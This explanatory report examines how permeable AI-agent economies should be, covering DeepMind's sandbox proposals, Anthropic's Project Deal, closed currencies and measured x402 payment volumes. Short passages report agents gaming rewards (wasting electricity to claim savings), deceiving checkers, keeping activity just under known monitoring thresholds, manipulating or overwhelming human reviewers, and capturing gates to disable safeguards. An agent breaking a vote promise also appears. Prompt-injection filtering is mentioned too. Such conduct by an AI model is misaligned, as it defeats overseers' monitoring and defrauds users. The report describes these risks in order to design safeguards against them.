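# Sandbox Agent Economies and How Permeable Their Boundary with the Human Economy Should Be

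## What is a sandbox agent economy?

A sandbox agent economy is a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, with a boundary between those markets and the existing human economy of people, firms and governments. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) gave the subject its main definitions in *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper. They assume that, unless something changes, such an economy will emerge by accident and be wide open to the human one. How open it should be is disputed. An open boundary lets agents do useful work for people, but it also means a crash among agents can cost people money.

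### Following one payment

In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, two people want the same holiday room on the same date. Their respective AI assistants, agents A and B, both approach agent C, which handles the booking. The assistants also know that one user cares about the beach and the other about public transport, and that both have other errands pending. Agent A gives way, and agent B pays it for the concession in a virtual currency that agents use among themselves. Agent A can spend the money later on a request that matters more to its user.

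The payment is now in agent A's balance and hasn't changed anyone's bank account. If the rules let A's user sell the agent currency for dollars, the payment can end up in a bank. Otherwise, A can only spend it with other agents that accept it. The hotel presumably wants ordinary money for the room, so even this small trade involves the human economy.

Agents have already made trades that people then honoured. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long experiment in December 2025 in which agents built on the AI company's Claude models haggled over the belongings of 69 employees. One agent offered $3 for nineteen ping-pong balls, the seller's agent accepted, and the seller brought the balls to the office. Each employee had a $100 budget, and after the experiment Anthropic gave each of them a gift card for that amount, plus the value of what they had sold and minus the value of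 what they had bought. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and all of that money left the market through the gift cards, which Anthropic controlled.

Other payments can cross the boundary directly. *Who's actually paying*, by the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, explains how this works under x402, a protocol that builds payment into an ordinary web request. Software requests a resource, and the server replies with a price. The software then repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay, and an intermediary checks the signature and records the transfer on a blockchain. The organisation behind Stellar, a blockchain network that handles x402 payments, advertises that an agent's payment there can trigger a payout in local currency through partners such as the money-transfer company MoneyGram. The money is harder to trace when the agent that receives it pays another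 agent. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* points out that there is no settled way to reverse a payment that went wrong once money moves through chains of agents.

### Agents and permeability

An AI agent, for these purposes, is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can act, for example by buying a service, without approval of each step. The definition in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary of work by an OECD expert group, is looser: a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools to reach specific goals. The stricter wording helps here because software that has to ask its user before every purchase can trade no faster than the user answers. In Project Deal the agents never went back to their owners for a signature, even in the middle of a bidding war. (Anthropic added that it does not think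 agents should work this way outside an experiment.)

Tomašev and colleagues define permeability as the extent to which events inside the agent economy affect the outside, and vice versa. They expect the right degree of permeability to differ by sector. Agents for high-risk work would go through a trial in an impermeable sandbox, which agents for low-risk work may not need.

### Origin and boundary

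The framework classifies agent economies by their origin and by their boundary with the human economy. Somebody can build an agent economy intentionally, or it can arise spontaneously as more people put agents to work. Its boundary can be permeable or impermeable. Origin and permeability are independent, so there are four combinations, and each has an approximate example.

An intentional and impermeable economy is the easiest to recognise. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Microsoft, simulates a market in which assistant agents look for Mexican restaurants and contractors for invented customers, while service agents answer for invented businesses. The agents can search, send messages, propose orders and pay. The experiments exposed a serious flaw in the agents' behaviour without affecting any real business. Every model tested was so inclined to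 take the first proposal it received that a fast reply was worth 10 to 30 times as much as a good offer.

Project Deal's ping-pong trade belongs to an intentional and permeable economy, because Anthropic designed the market and real goods changed hands. Anthropic ran four copies of that market at once but promised to carry out the deals from only one, and that promise made that copy permeable. In one of the other copies, an agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, but the bike was never handed over. The same buyer agreed to pay $65 when a stronger model acted for the same seller. The mix of models differed between copies, but this doesn't explain why only one was permeable, because one of the other three had the same participants and used the same model for every agent as the real one did.

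The nearest example of a spontaneous and permeable economy is the trade that now runs over open payment systems such as x402. Engineers designed the protocol, but nobody planned an economy around it or decided who may take part. The example is imperfect because anyone who can write a script can use x402, and TRM Labs found that most of the volume does not come from agents.

The closest example of an agent economy that is both spontaneous and impermeable is the experiment in *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026). The researchers placed six identical agents in each of 24 small closed worlds for 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of "energy", used 3 units a day plus a small amount each time it called its language model, and dropped out at zero. The only way to create new energy was to solve cybersecurity puzzles, of which each world offered three a day. Nobody gave the agents an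 economic strategy, but in the twelve worlds of the main comparison they made 86 transfers of energy to one another, including loans, and a few agents traded votes for access to the puzzles. Two of those twelve worlds had no transfers, and neither did a separate world without puzzles. When the researchers removed the consequences of running out of energy, transfers fell from 41 to 1. The trading was unscripted, but Zhang and Shang wrote the rules that made energy scarce, supplied the command for transferring it and kept the worlds closed. An agent economy that closed itself off without such help would need some natural obstacle. Tomašev and colleagues mention one possibility, that people and AIs might find it difficult to do business with each other.

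At the closed end of the boundary axis, they write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". If agent A can never turn its concession fee into anything its user wants, the user has given up a room for nothing. Agents also have to deal with people and ordinary businesses, which want ordinary currencies. The remark seems slightly at odds with the paper's approval of impermeable economies for safe experiments, but the two are consistent if "fully impermeable" means that not even findings get out. Bansal and colleagues' simulated restaurants serve no real customers, yet the project is useful because its findings leave the simulation.

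A fully permeable economy that arose spontaneously would, in practice, just be AI agents taking part in the human economy. It would have no separate currency, no rule about who may enter, and nothing to stop losses on one side from spreading to the other. Tomašev and colleagues still call it a sandbox so that they can compare this default with the alternatives, and because they regard permeability as something people can design, though collectively and with difficulty.

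### Other things called a sandbox

Programmers and regulators were using sandboxes before anyone proposed one for an economy. In computing, NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describes a system that runs an untrusted application while restricting its permissions, particularly its access to files and the network. An agent in a tightly restricted software sandbox can still have large economic effects outside it. Even if the agent can send only one kind of message, it can move money out of the sandbox if that message is a payment order.

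A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a product. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, dates the idea to British financial-technology regulation in 2016. The European Union's AI Act has since adopted it for AI, letting developers build and test a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision, where appropriate in real-world conditions. Under the Act's *Chapter VI*, national authorities must have such sandboxes running by 2 August 2027. Hong Kong already has one for AI agents. According to Cheng (2026), in *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox*, 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners will use it to test 36 uses, including risk management and fraud prevention. An agent that screens a bank's transactions for fraud need not trade with any other agent, so a trial of this kind is not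 an agent economy, though it could contain one. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using regulatory sandboxes to try out small agent economies on a specific job, such as running a university campus's energy grid or sharing out water in a farming district.

### What crosses the boundary

Tomašev and colleagues treat permeability as a single property. The breakdown below, which this report adds to their framework, separates what crosses the boundary from the direction in which it crosses.

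| What crosses | Into the agent economy | Out of the agent economy |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A user buys agent currency with dollars | An agent's earnings reach its user as a gift card or a bank payment |
| Goods and services | A hotel offers a room for agents to bid on | An agent does a job for an outside customer |
| Information | Outside prices, users' wishes, web pages written to trick agents | Prices among agents, research findings, a user's private budget |
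| Participants | A new agent or a person joins the market | An agent that trades inside starts trading on an outside exchange as well |

The money and goods rows follow the European Central Bank's *Virtual currency schemes* (2012), which sorted game and internet currencies by their links with the real economy through currency exchange and the purchase of real goods and services. Information needs its own row because agents act on what they read. Participants need one because the same agent or owner can hold positions on both sides of the boundary and carry a loss across it without any payment crossing it.

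A boundary can be closed in one row and open in another. No money enters or leaves Zhang and Shang's worlds, but the puzzles came from a public Google collection and the results went into a paper. Designers can also open a row deliberately and add a check. Tomašev and colleagues discuss "proof of personhood", a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human, which could let people claim a share of an agent currency while keeping out someone with a thousand fake accounts.

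### A simple measure

Permeability can be measured, at least for prices, by the pass-through, which is the percentage change in an outside price divided by the percentage change inside the agent economy that caused it. If agent assets fall 50% and this causes a related outside price to fall 1%, the pass-through is 1 divided by 50, or 0.02. A pass-through of 0 would mean that the outside price did not respond, and 1 would mean that it fell by the same percentage.

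The main difficulty is showing that one price change caused the other. If a rise in interest rates lowers both prices, the calculation can give the same 0.02 even though nothing crossed the boundary. The number also applies to only one price and one direction. If a 10% fall in outside share prices lowered agent asset prices by 5%, the inward pass-through would be 0.5, and the same boundary would appear much more permeable inward than outward.

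A small pass-through can still mean a large loss outside the sandbox. Suppose the agent assets were worth $1 billion, so that a 50% fall is a loss of $500 million. If the outside market is worth $100 billion, its 1% fall is a loss of $1 billion, twice the loss among the agents. The ratio is also unlikely to stay constant as the agent economy grows. Tomašev and colleagues note that the achievable insulation depends on how much of all economic activity runs through the sandbox. The ECB reasoned similarly in 2012 when it judged that virtual currencies could not endanger financial stability. It cited their limited connection with the real economy, their low volume and the small number of users who accepted them, but warned that the assessment could change if use grew.

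Prices do not reflect every harm. Cheating between agents in a sealed simulation is a finding for researchers to study, but in a permeable economy the same behaviour is fraud against a person. A price pass-through of 0.02 would not reveal that fraud.

### Kinds of currency

How freely money crosses the boundary depends first on what kind of currency the agents use. The ECB's classification is still convenient, and it has three types: closed, one-way and two-way. The rules of a closed currency forbid exchanging it for ordinary money in either direction. The ECB's example is the gold that players earn and spend in the online game World of Warcraft. A one-way currency can be bought with ordinary money but not changed back, like the Facebook Credits introduced in 2009. A two-way currency can be both bought and sold, like Bitcoin or the Linden Dollars of the virtual world Second Life.

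These labels describe only the money row of the table. The ECB observed that some one-way currencies could buy real goods and services, so value can leave as merchandise even though no one can exchange the currency for ordinary money. Agent B could pay for the holiday room with any of the three kinds of money, and the effect on the human economy would depend on which kind it used.

A stablecoin is a blockchain token meant to keep a fixed value against an ordinary currency, usually because its issuer holds reserves to back it. The FCA's *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) describes how Britain's financial regulator had a group of would-be issuers test proposed rules for UK stablecoins in its regulatory sandbox. Agents that pay each other over x402 on Stellar already use stablecoins. People can exchange ordinary money for these tokens and back again,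 so an agent economy that runs on them starts out with money able to flow both in and out, and anyone who wants it less permeable has to add restrictions afterwards.

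## How would a deliberately bounded agent economy work?

Designers can start with a closed market and decide which openings to make, instead of adding restrictions to an open one. *Virtual Agent Economies* sketches how they might do this. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) add most of the engineering detail, though they concede that many of the measures still need to be developed.

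The earlier paper proposes the boundary mainly to stop a financial crisis among agents from spreading. The later paper also considers agents that pool their skills until the group can do anything a person routinely can, although no single agent could. A boundary designed for such groups has to withstand deliberate escape attempts as well as accidents.

### Who may enter

Under the rules in *Distributional AGI Safety*, each agent has a cryptographic identifier, such as a public key, in a central directory. The market admits the agent only after tying that identifier to its owner's verified legal identity. The same link extends to any agents it creates, so a victim of fraud can find a person or company to hold responsible even when the culprit was created by another agent. Each agent registers a role, such as "data analyst", which determines the tools it may use and the databases it may read.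 It must also meet minimum safety standards, including a reliable way for authorised overseers to stop it.

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes looser registration. Tomašev and colleagues suggest decentralised identifiers, which the agent or its owner controls without a central authority, including a simple kind for agents that exist for only one task. These disposable identifiers are convenient, but an agent that cheats under one can return under another. Miller and Drexler (1988) noticed this problem in *Markets and Computation*, where they proposed a market among computer programs. Blacklists fail if new names are easy to get, so they preferred to rely on records of good behaviour, and a newcomer without a record could post a cash bond.

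The later DeepMind paper has a similar bond, which an agent posts before taking on high-consequence work and forfeits if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. Strict entry rules require safety checks that take computing power and time, so a careful agent may lose business to a careless one wherever both can trade. The proposed remedy is a safety certificate that lets its holder charge more, which works only if customers care about the certificate.

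### What agents would trade, and in what money

In these plans, agents mostly trade things they need for their own work, such as computing power, access to private datasets, specialised tools and priority in a queue. Robots could also sell their time. In one example from Tomašev and colleagues, an agent pays a nearby robot to do a job, and the robot first pays a third agent for advice on whether the price is fair.

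Agents could pay for all this with existing money, but according to the paper, a separate currency would partly insulate the rest of the economy from their high-speed trading. Suppose agents bid the price of an hour of computing up from 10 credits to 100, and the price then falls to 5. An agent that bought at 100 has lost 95 credits. If credits buy only services inside the market, its user loses some priority in future queues but keeps the same bank balance. If the agents had traded in stablecoins instead, at a dollar per credit, the user would have lost $95.

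A separate currency also creates an exchange between credits and dollars, which the operator can monitor or restrict. Tomašev and colleagues suggest some human oversight of it. They also like the idea of several specialised currencies, so that trouble in one is less likely to spread. Another idea they like is tying a currency to shared computing power, as some cryptocurrencies have tried to do. None of this protects people from losing the agents' services. If a hospital relies on agents to schedule its operations and they run out of credits, its scheduling is disrupted even though no dollars have moved.

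Closed currencies of this kind can work. Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, describes one he helped design for Feeding America, a charity that distributes about 300 million pounds of donated food a year among 210 regional food banks. Until 2005, each food bank waited its turn to be offered food, so Idaho's could be offered potatoes when its warehouse was already full of them. Since then, the food banks have bid for truckloads in a currency called shares, which they cannot exchange for real money. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) reports that the auctions still run twice a day.

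Feeding America chose an artificial currency for fairness. Real money would have favoured the food banks that were best at raising funds, whereas the charity could hand out shares according to the number of poor people in each area. Every midnight, it redistributes the shares that food banks spent that day, again by need. If the supply of food grows by 5% from one year to the next, the number of shares also grows by 5%, which keeps prices roughly stable and helps food banks judge what to bid. An issuer of agent currency would need a similar rule, particularly if the supply of computing power grew quickly.

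In theory, a currency that nobody can cash in could still motivate its users. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, imagine drivers who bid non-tradable "karma" for a place in a motorway's priority lane. Those who get in pay their karma, and at the end of the day the system shares out the payments among all users. A driver in no hurry today has a reason to give way and save her karma for a day when she is late, much as Agent A did when it gave up the holiday room. This works only if users expect to come back, since otherwise they have no reason to save. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) identifies only one known real-life case, the food-bank auctions.

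### Auctions with equal budgets

Tomašev and colleagues would like agents to bargain for their users with equal purchasing power, even when the agents are unequal. They borrow the method from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwreck survivors dividing an island's resources by auction, each starting with the same budget. The result should pass the "envy test", meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own.

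In a small example, three users receive 100 credits each, and their agents bid for a night of computing time, a week's access to a dataset and a priority slot. Each agent bids what each item is worth to its user. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and unspent credits keep their full value for later auctions.

| User | Bid for computing | Bid for dataset | Bid for priority slot | Wins | Pays | Credits left |
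|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 10 | 25 | Computing | 40 | 60 |
| Ben | 40 | 45 | 15 | Dataset | 20 | 80 |
| Chloe | 30 | 20 | 30 | Priority slot | 25 | 75 |

To apply the test, each user adds up what every outcome would be worth to them, including the leftover credits. Ana's own outcome is worth 60 + 60 = 120 to her. Ben's would be worth only 10 + 80 = 90 to her, because she has little use for the dataset.

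| Value to | Ana's outcome | Ben's outcome | Chloe's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | **120** | 90 | 100 |
| Ben | 100 | **125** | 90 |
| Chloe | 90 | 100 | **105** |

Each user's own outcome has the highest value in their row, so the auction passes. Even with equal starting budgets, it would fail if Ben's agent misunderstood what the dataset is for and bid 5 instead of 45. Chloe's agent would then win the dataset for 10 credits, on top of the priority slot, and have 65 credits left. Ben would have 100 credits and nothing else, while Chloe's outcome would be worth 45 + 15 + 65 = 125 to him.

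Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and Anthropic's Project Deal suggests that it matters in practice. Everyone there had the same budget, but in two of the four copies of the market some people had a weaker model. Anthropic estimates that, for the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People hardly noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale, they rated the fairness of deals by the stronger model 4.05 on average and deals by the weaker one 4.06. Those agents were haggling, so an auction might narrow the gap, but the result is a problem for the envy test because users won't envy an outcome if they don't realise that a better agent could have got it for them.

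*Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, notes that it is unusual to argue for markets on grounds of equality. Heath (2004) raises a different objection in *Dworkin's auction*, arguing that Dworkin misunderstood his own mechanism and that the auction has no conceptual connection to freedom from envy. An allocation can certainly be free from envy without an auction. If the three lots can be split, giving each user a third of everything also passes the envy test, since nobody envies a bundle identical to their own. But the users would then get goods worth about 92 credits to them in total, compared with 135 in the auction. The best argument for the auction may be that it puts resources where people value them most without giving anyone a larger budget.

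An auction also leaves out anyone who has no agent or does not want one. Tomašev and colleagues say these people would need an additional mechanism, but do not settle on one. Feeding America had a similar problem with small food banks that had never bid online, so it let them delegate their bidding to one of its employees.

### Paying agents for progress on a public goal

With equal budgets, users decide what their agents pursue. In a "mission economy", a public body chooses a goal and the market rewards agents for progress towards it. The idea comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on how governments can shape markets around large social problems. A smart contract (a program that pays automatically once its conditions are met) could check the agents' results and then release credits to them.

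A university that wants to use less electricity at peak times, for example, could pay a building's agent one credit for each kilowatt-hour it moves to the night, and let agents spend credits on computing time. A chemistry laboratory's agent might run its freezers harder at night, and the library's agent might charge the batteries early, without anyone drawing up a central timetable. Measurement is the weak point. If the university compares each building's consumption with the previous week's, an agent can waste electricity one week and collect credits for "saving" it the next. Tomašev and colleagues list this kind of reward hacking among the obstacles, along with agents that deceive whoever is checking their work.

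They also report that mission-oriented policies have yet to produce results in many of the areas where people have proposed them, and they pass on five criticisms by Kirchherr and colleagues:

- **Normativity bias.** Supporters take the goal for granted, although a complicated problem may not reduce to a simple target.
- **Top-down governance.** Central decision-makers have failings of their own.
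- **Stakeholder monotony.** Too narrow a group takes part, and the work of charities and local initiatives gets too little credit.
- **Winner-picking.** The way a policy measures success can favour a particular technology or industry from the start.
- **Unintended consequences.** Progress on one goal can damage another, as when an environmental mission holds back growth in poorer countries.

Their main answer is to pay for outcomes and leave the method open. This is a reasonable way to avoid picking winners, since the university would pay for the saving whether it came from freezers or batteries. It helps much less when the goal is badly chosen. They suspect that agents, whose incentives are programmable, may be easier to coordinate than people, but this would also make agents quicker to pursue the wrong target. They do say that the mission should come out of a democratic process, which market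 design cannot provide.

### Gates and the people who watch them

*Distributional AGI Safety* recommends a sandbox in which the designers define and monitor every channel in or out. It uses the term "leakage problem" for the conflict between the safety of complete isolation and the usefulness of contact with the outside.

In a deliberately bounded economy, an agent booking a real hotel room cannot browse the web freely. It gets prices through a vetted data interface, and filters remove hidden instructions that attackers have planted to hijack it. Firewalls also separate the sandbox's nested sub-markets, so an agent in the market for running code, for example, cannot directly call one in the market for data. The request has to go through a monitored gateway that is deliberately cumbersome. A person has to approve the booking agent's payment or message before it can affect a real hotel.

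Software can enforce the internal boundaries unusually well. Miller and Drexler pointed out that a computer system can make a rule impossible to break, whereas the law can only punish people for breaking it. In their scheme, one program can contact another only if it was given access when it was created, got access from a program that already had it, or created the other program itself. A firewall built on this principle does not need to recognise bad behaviour, but it depends on no program passing its access to one that should not have it.

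The DeepMind paper acknowledges that the human check is less reliable, because people may be unable to keep up with the volume and a highly capable system might try to overwhelm or manipulate them. Even in a modest sandbox, 1,000 agents each attempting one outgoing action a minute would produce 1.44 million a day. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each can get through 960 in an eight-hour shift, so the sandbox would need 1,500 reviewers a day, all of whom would have to stay alert.

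*Virtual Agent Economies* therefore proposes that software do most of the checking. Automated systems would monitor every trade and enforce the basic rules. When they flag something suspicious, a second layer of software could freeze the account while it gathers evidence, and people would see only the cases that are new, complicated or very costly. If 1% of the actions above reached a person, 15 reviewers would be enough, but people would be relying on the software to pick out the cases that need human review.

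The later paper anticipates that agents will learn to stay just below any threshold they know about, so it proposes keeping the thresholds secret and changing them. It would also add circuit breakers, which slow or stop trading when activity looks abnormal. All of these controls give a lot of power to whoever runs the gates. The paper warns that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture that infrastructure and turn off the safeguards.

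### What a conversion cap slows and what it misses

Instead of judging each payment, the gate between credits and dollars can simply limit the total. Tomašev and colleagues mention a low limit on exchange in connection with community currencies, as a milder alternative to banning exchange altogether. (Designers could also charge a fee for converting, much as some governments have taxed money that crosses their borders.)

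Suppose an agent economy has issued 1,000,000 credits, and the issuer redeems each for $1 but redeems no more than 2% of the original stock a day. At most $20,000 can leave daily, so redeeming half the credits takes at least 25 days, even if every holder wants to get out. Without a cap, fast agents could present all the credits within minutes. If the limit were instead 2% of the credits still outstanding, it would shrink each day, and redeeming half would take at least 35 days.

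The delay gives people time to work out what has gone wrong. A thief who stole 300,000 credits would need at least 15 days to redeem them, even if they got the whole daily allowance, and the operator could freeze the account in the meantime. The cap also means the issuer doesn't have to sell all its reserves at once.

But the cap can't make up for missing reserves. An issuer with only $400,000 could meet every redemption for 20 days before anyone discovered that the rest of the money was missing. The cap may even encourage a rush, because a holder who expects a long queue has a reason to join it early.

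Holders who don't want to wait can bypass the official exchange. One might sell 100,000 credits for 80 cents each to a more patient buyer. The seller's agent transfers the credits to the buyer's agent in what looks like payment for a service, and the buyer sends $80,000 to the seller's bank account. That is four times the daily limit, and the exchange has no record of it. The operator might notice the service's unusually high price, but only if it examines payments within the market as well as those that cross its boundary.

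A loan can have the same effect without a sale. Suppose a lender outside the sandbox advances $70,000 and accepts 100,000 credits as security. If doubts about the issuer then push the side-market price down to 50 cents, the security is worth $50,000. The borrower can walk away, leaving the lender $20,000 short. The loss has reached the human economy even though nobody has converted any credits. The cap also doesn't cover goods, so if agents can buy gift cards with credits, their owners can still move value out of the sandbox.

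### Closed markets for computing

Computer scientists were designing closed markets long before there were AI agents to use them. In Miller and Drexler's 1988 "agoric" proposal, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, pieces of software buy processor time and storage from whoever owns the machine, pass the cost on to the programs they serve, and may add a royalty. *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) sets out the mechanisms, in which programs bid for processor time at auction and pay rent for storage. If no other program will pay to keep a piece of data in memory, the system deletes it, so no central program has to clear out unused data.

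Google later ran a real market in which its engineering teams used "budget dollars" from the company to trade processor capacity, memory and disk space in its various computing clusters (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009, *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*). Each auction started with higher prices in crowded clusters, then raised the price of any resource in excess demand until supply was sufficient. About 100 bidders took part, and Google held six auctions over several months. Some large teams sold their space in crowded clusters and moved to cheaper ones, while others paid a large premium to avoid the engineering work of moving. Bidders also learned quickly, with the median gap between a winning bid and the final price falling from 0.92% to 0.09% over the last three auctions.

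Little could leave either market as money. In the agoric design, if the user owns the machine and all the software on it, every payment is the user paying themselves. Google issued the budget dollars, owned the computers and employed the bidders, and an outsider would have had no obvious use for a disk quota in one of its clusters. The markets were not isolated in other ways, since Google's trades moved real workloads between data centres. The closed currency also did not prevent problems within Google's market. Some teams profited from price differences between auctions, and Google had to redesign its budgeting to discourage hoarding.

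These examples are encouraging, but they are easy cases. The agoric market was only a proposal, so nobody had a reason to break out of it, and Google could discipline any employee who tried to break out of its own. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues observed in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that markets for computing had not caught on widely. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* describes one reason. In its auctions for shared research machines, some users could not accept the uncertainty of bidding, so the designers had to let them buy immediately at a higher price.

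An economy for AI agents would have many owners, and some would want to be paid in ordinary money. Miller and Drexler also wanted this, hoping that programmers would earn royalties from their software and that people could earn money by letting strangers use their idle personal computers. They expected machines that did not trust one another to use various local currencies, with exchange rates among them.

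## Are agent economies forming without a designer?

Agent economies are forming without a designer, but only to a small extent. In one laboratory experiment, AI agents began to pass resources to each other without being told to trade, though only where the researchers had given them scarce work to compete for. On the open internet, software pays for services through x402, and nobody planned an economy around it. Those payments run into the hundreds of millions, but most of them move money between wallets that appear to be linked. By one estimate, AI agents account for only a few thousand dollars a month.

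### Exchange in a closed laboratory

The agents in Zhang and Shang's closed worlds needed energy to keep going and could create more only by solving puzzles. In the one world without puzzles, agents could also transfer energy but never did, although they sent 76 public messages and elected leaders. Zhang and Shang infer that agents need productive work before they exchange anything. The evidence is thin, because two of the twelve main worlds had puzzles and still no transfers, so the lack of transfers in the one world without puzzles could be chance.

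The transfers that did take place look more like help than trade. The 86 transfers in the main comparison totaled 135 units of energy and averaged about 1.6, roughly half the fixed daily charge. In 34 cases the recipient had too little energy for the next day's charge, and in 32 of those the transfer made up the difference. Zhang and Shang also counted 18 loans, each with a mention of the debt and a transfer back within a day.

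Agents bargained harder over access to the puzzles. In six of the twelve worlds, an elected agent decided who could work on them, and candidates offered places in return for votes. One candidate won after making such a promise, but left its supporter out and later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it." In the other six worlds, the winner had only a title, and the system handed out the puzzles at random. Inequality, measured on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines access to work with energy holdings, was 0.085 higher where the winner had real power. The agents chose their own tactics, but the researchers wrote the rule that produced the extra inequality.

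None of this amounts to a market. Each world had six agents, which started out identical and had only energy and favours to exchange. Zhang and Shang report no going rate for a loan or a vote. *Diagon* (2026) describes a laboratory market with prices, but its designers made trade compulsory. Agents cannot carry out the tasks their principals give them, so they have to post each task on an open market, where other agents submit sealed bids. At regular intervals the system removes the poorest agent and copies the richest. An experiment like this can show how agents set prices, but not whether they would have started trading on their own.

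### How an x402 payment works

The cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for things over the web, in May 2025. It is named after 402 "Payment Required", a long-dormant status code in the web's technical standards. When an agent requests something from a seller, the seller's server replies with this code and its price. The agent repeats its request with a signed authorisation for the payment, usually in USDC, a stablecoin issued by Circle. An intermediary, called a facilitator, checks the signature, submits the transfer to a blockchain and pays the network fee, or gas. The server then sends what the agent asked for.

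A settlement is a completed transfer on the blockchain. A person usually supplies the money beforehand. Grigera Naón (2026) explains in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that a developer puts stablecoins in the agent's wallet, and the agent then spends them without asking about each purchase.

This trade is permeable to the human economy from the start because it runs on money that people can exchange for dollars. TRM Labs found that 99.6% of the value settled through x402 was in USDC. A designer who wanted to restrict flows between the two economies would have no obvious place to do so. TRM Labs similarly notes that payment controls such as a confirmation step or a hold assume that a person makes the decision.

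### Who pays whom on Base

The most thorough count is in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which covers x402 on Base, a blockchain started at Coinbase, over 280 days from September 2025 to June 2026. It reports 136.7 million settlements worth $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each.

Ling and colleagues then had to distinguish real customers from operators paying themselves. Investigators of fake trading usually look for automation, identical amounts and many wallets with a common source of funds, but honest agents show all of these signs too. A company may fund a thousand agents from one account, and each may pay a tenth of a cent for the same service all day. An honest seller, however, has no reason to send its takings back to whoever funded its customers, so the researchers tested whether the money leaves the payer's cluster, the group of wallets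 linked to the payer.

To build the clusters, they traced who had funded the wallets that paid the largest recipients. They grouped wallets that shared a dedicated funder, or whose addresses had an improbable pattern in common, and followed the money after each payment. This gave three categories:

| Category | What the blockchain shows | Share of settlements | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
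| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or no money ever leaves the cluster | 21.2% | $23.9 million | 54.1% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient are in one linked cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | $7.4 million | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside any cluster linked to the payer | 15.0% | $12.8 million | 29.1% |

In one of the largest clusters, a funder supplied 337 wallets with $40 or $50 at a time. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which took in $415,765 and sent 98.3% of it back to the funder. The remaining $6,917 left the cluster, so Ling and colleagues classed the payments as internal rather than fictitious. They don't accuse the operator of having no real business. A platform that holds money for its customers might record its internal accounts on a blockchain. But such payments aren't evidence of millions of purchases by independent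 buyers.

Ling and colleagues conclude that independent trade was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure counts everything they could not prove fictitious, including all internal payments. Without those payments, it would be $12.8 million. The lower figure counts only payments for services in Coinbase's public catalogue by payers with no known link to the seller. It would be higher if the researchers could identify private services outside the catalogue, and lower if they missed links between some payers and sellers. The upper figure is 108 times the lower one, and researchers can't narrow the gap using blockchain data alone.

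The number of payments is a particularly poor measure because it costs so little to inflate. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million settlements for about $355,583 in network fees, or about a quarter of a cent each. A second sampling method gave $142,996. The facilitators pay those fees, so an operator who sends money in a circle gets nearly all of it back. Operators also have a reason to inflate the count, because public rankings sort services by completed payments and some token projects promote themselves on the same number. In November 2025, three wallets made 27.1 million payments, almost all to themselves, and then stopped within two seconds of one another. The largest sustained fall in the count began on 1 January 2026, the day the largest facilitator started charging for each settlement. Some operators were winding down their campaigns in the same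 weeks, so the fee may not be the only cause.

The payments also don't form the network one would expect if agents were trading with each other. Twenty groups, each with many payers around a central recipient, account for 93% of the settlements. Among the 40 largest recipients, a typical pair has no payers in common, and money rarely flows back from a seller to a buyer or on to a third party. An electricity company's bills would form the same pattern, so it isn't suspicious in itself, but it shows little of the kind of trade in which agent A spends its concession fee with another agent.

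Even the customers most likely to be genuine may not be very autonomous. The wallets that pay for catalogue services are busier at some times of day than others, while the operators' clusters are almost equally active around the clock. Ling and colleagues interpret this daily pattern as a sign of human demand, which suggests that people start many of these purchases.

### How much of the trade comes from agents

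An independent buyer on x402 can still be an ordinary script rather than an agent. TRM Labs tried to estimate agents' share of payments, starting from $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains. It removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. It then applied two tests for agents. The looser test accepted any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The stricter test also required activity over several months, plus either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller.

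Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining value passed, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. TRM Labs estimates that the agents currently spend $5,000 to $11,000 a month. The method would miss an agent that buys one service repeatedly at a fixed price, which TRM Labs acknowledges many agents may do. The true figure could therefore be several times higher, though it would still be very small.

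Later counts are much larger, but they don't change the conclusion much. *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), by the blockchain data company Bitquery, covers August 2026. It includes every USDC transfer that uses the same kind of signed authorisation as x402, whether or not x402 was involved. A single contract for moving USDC between blockchains accounts for 88% of the money. Two repeating patterns make up 83% of the very small payments that Bitquery attributes to agents. One is a wallet on Base that paid the same address 13.2 million times in 52 days. The other is a cycle of 5.7 million one-cent payments on Polygon, totalling about $57,000.

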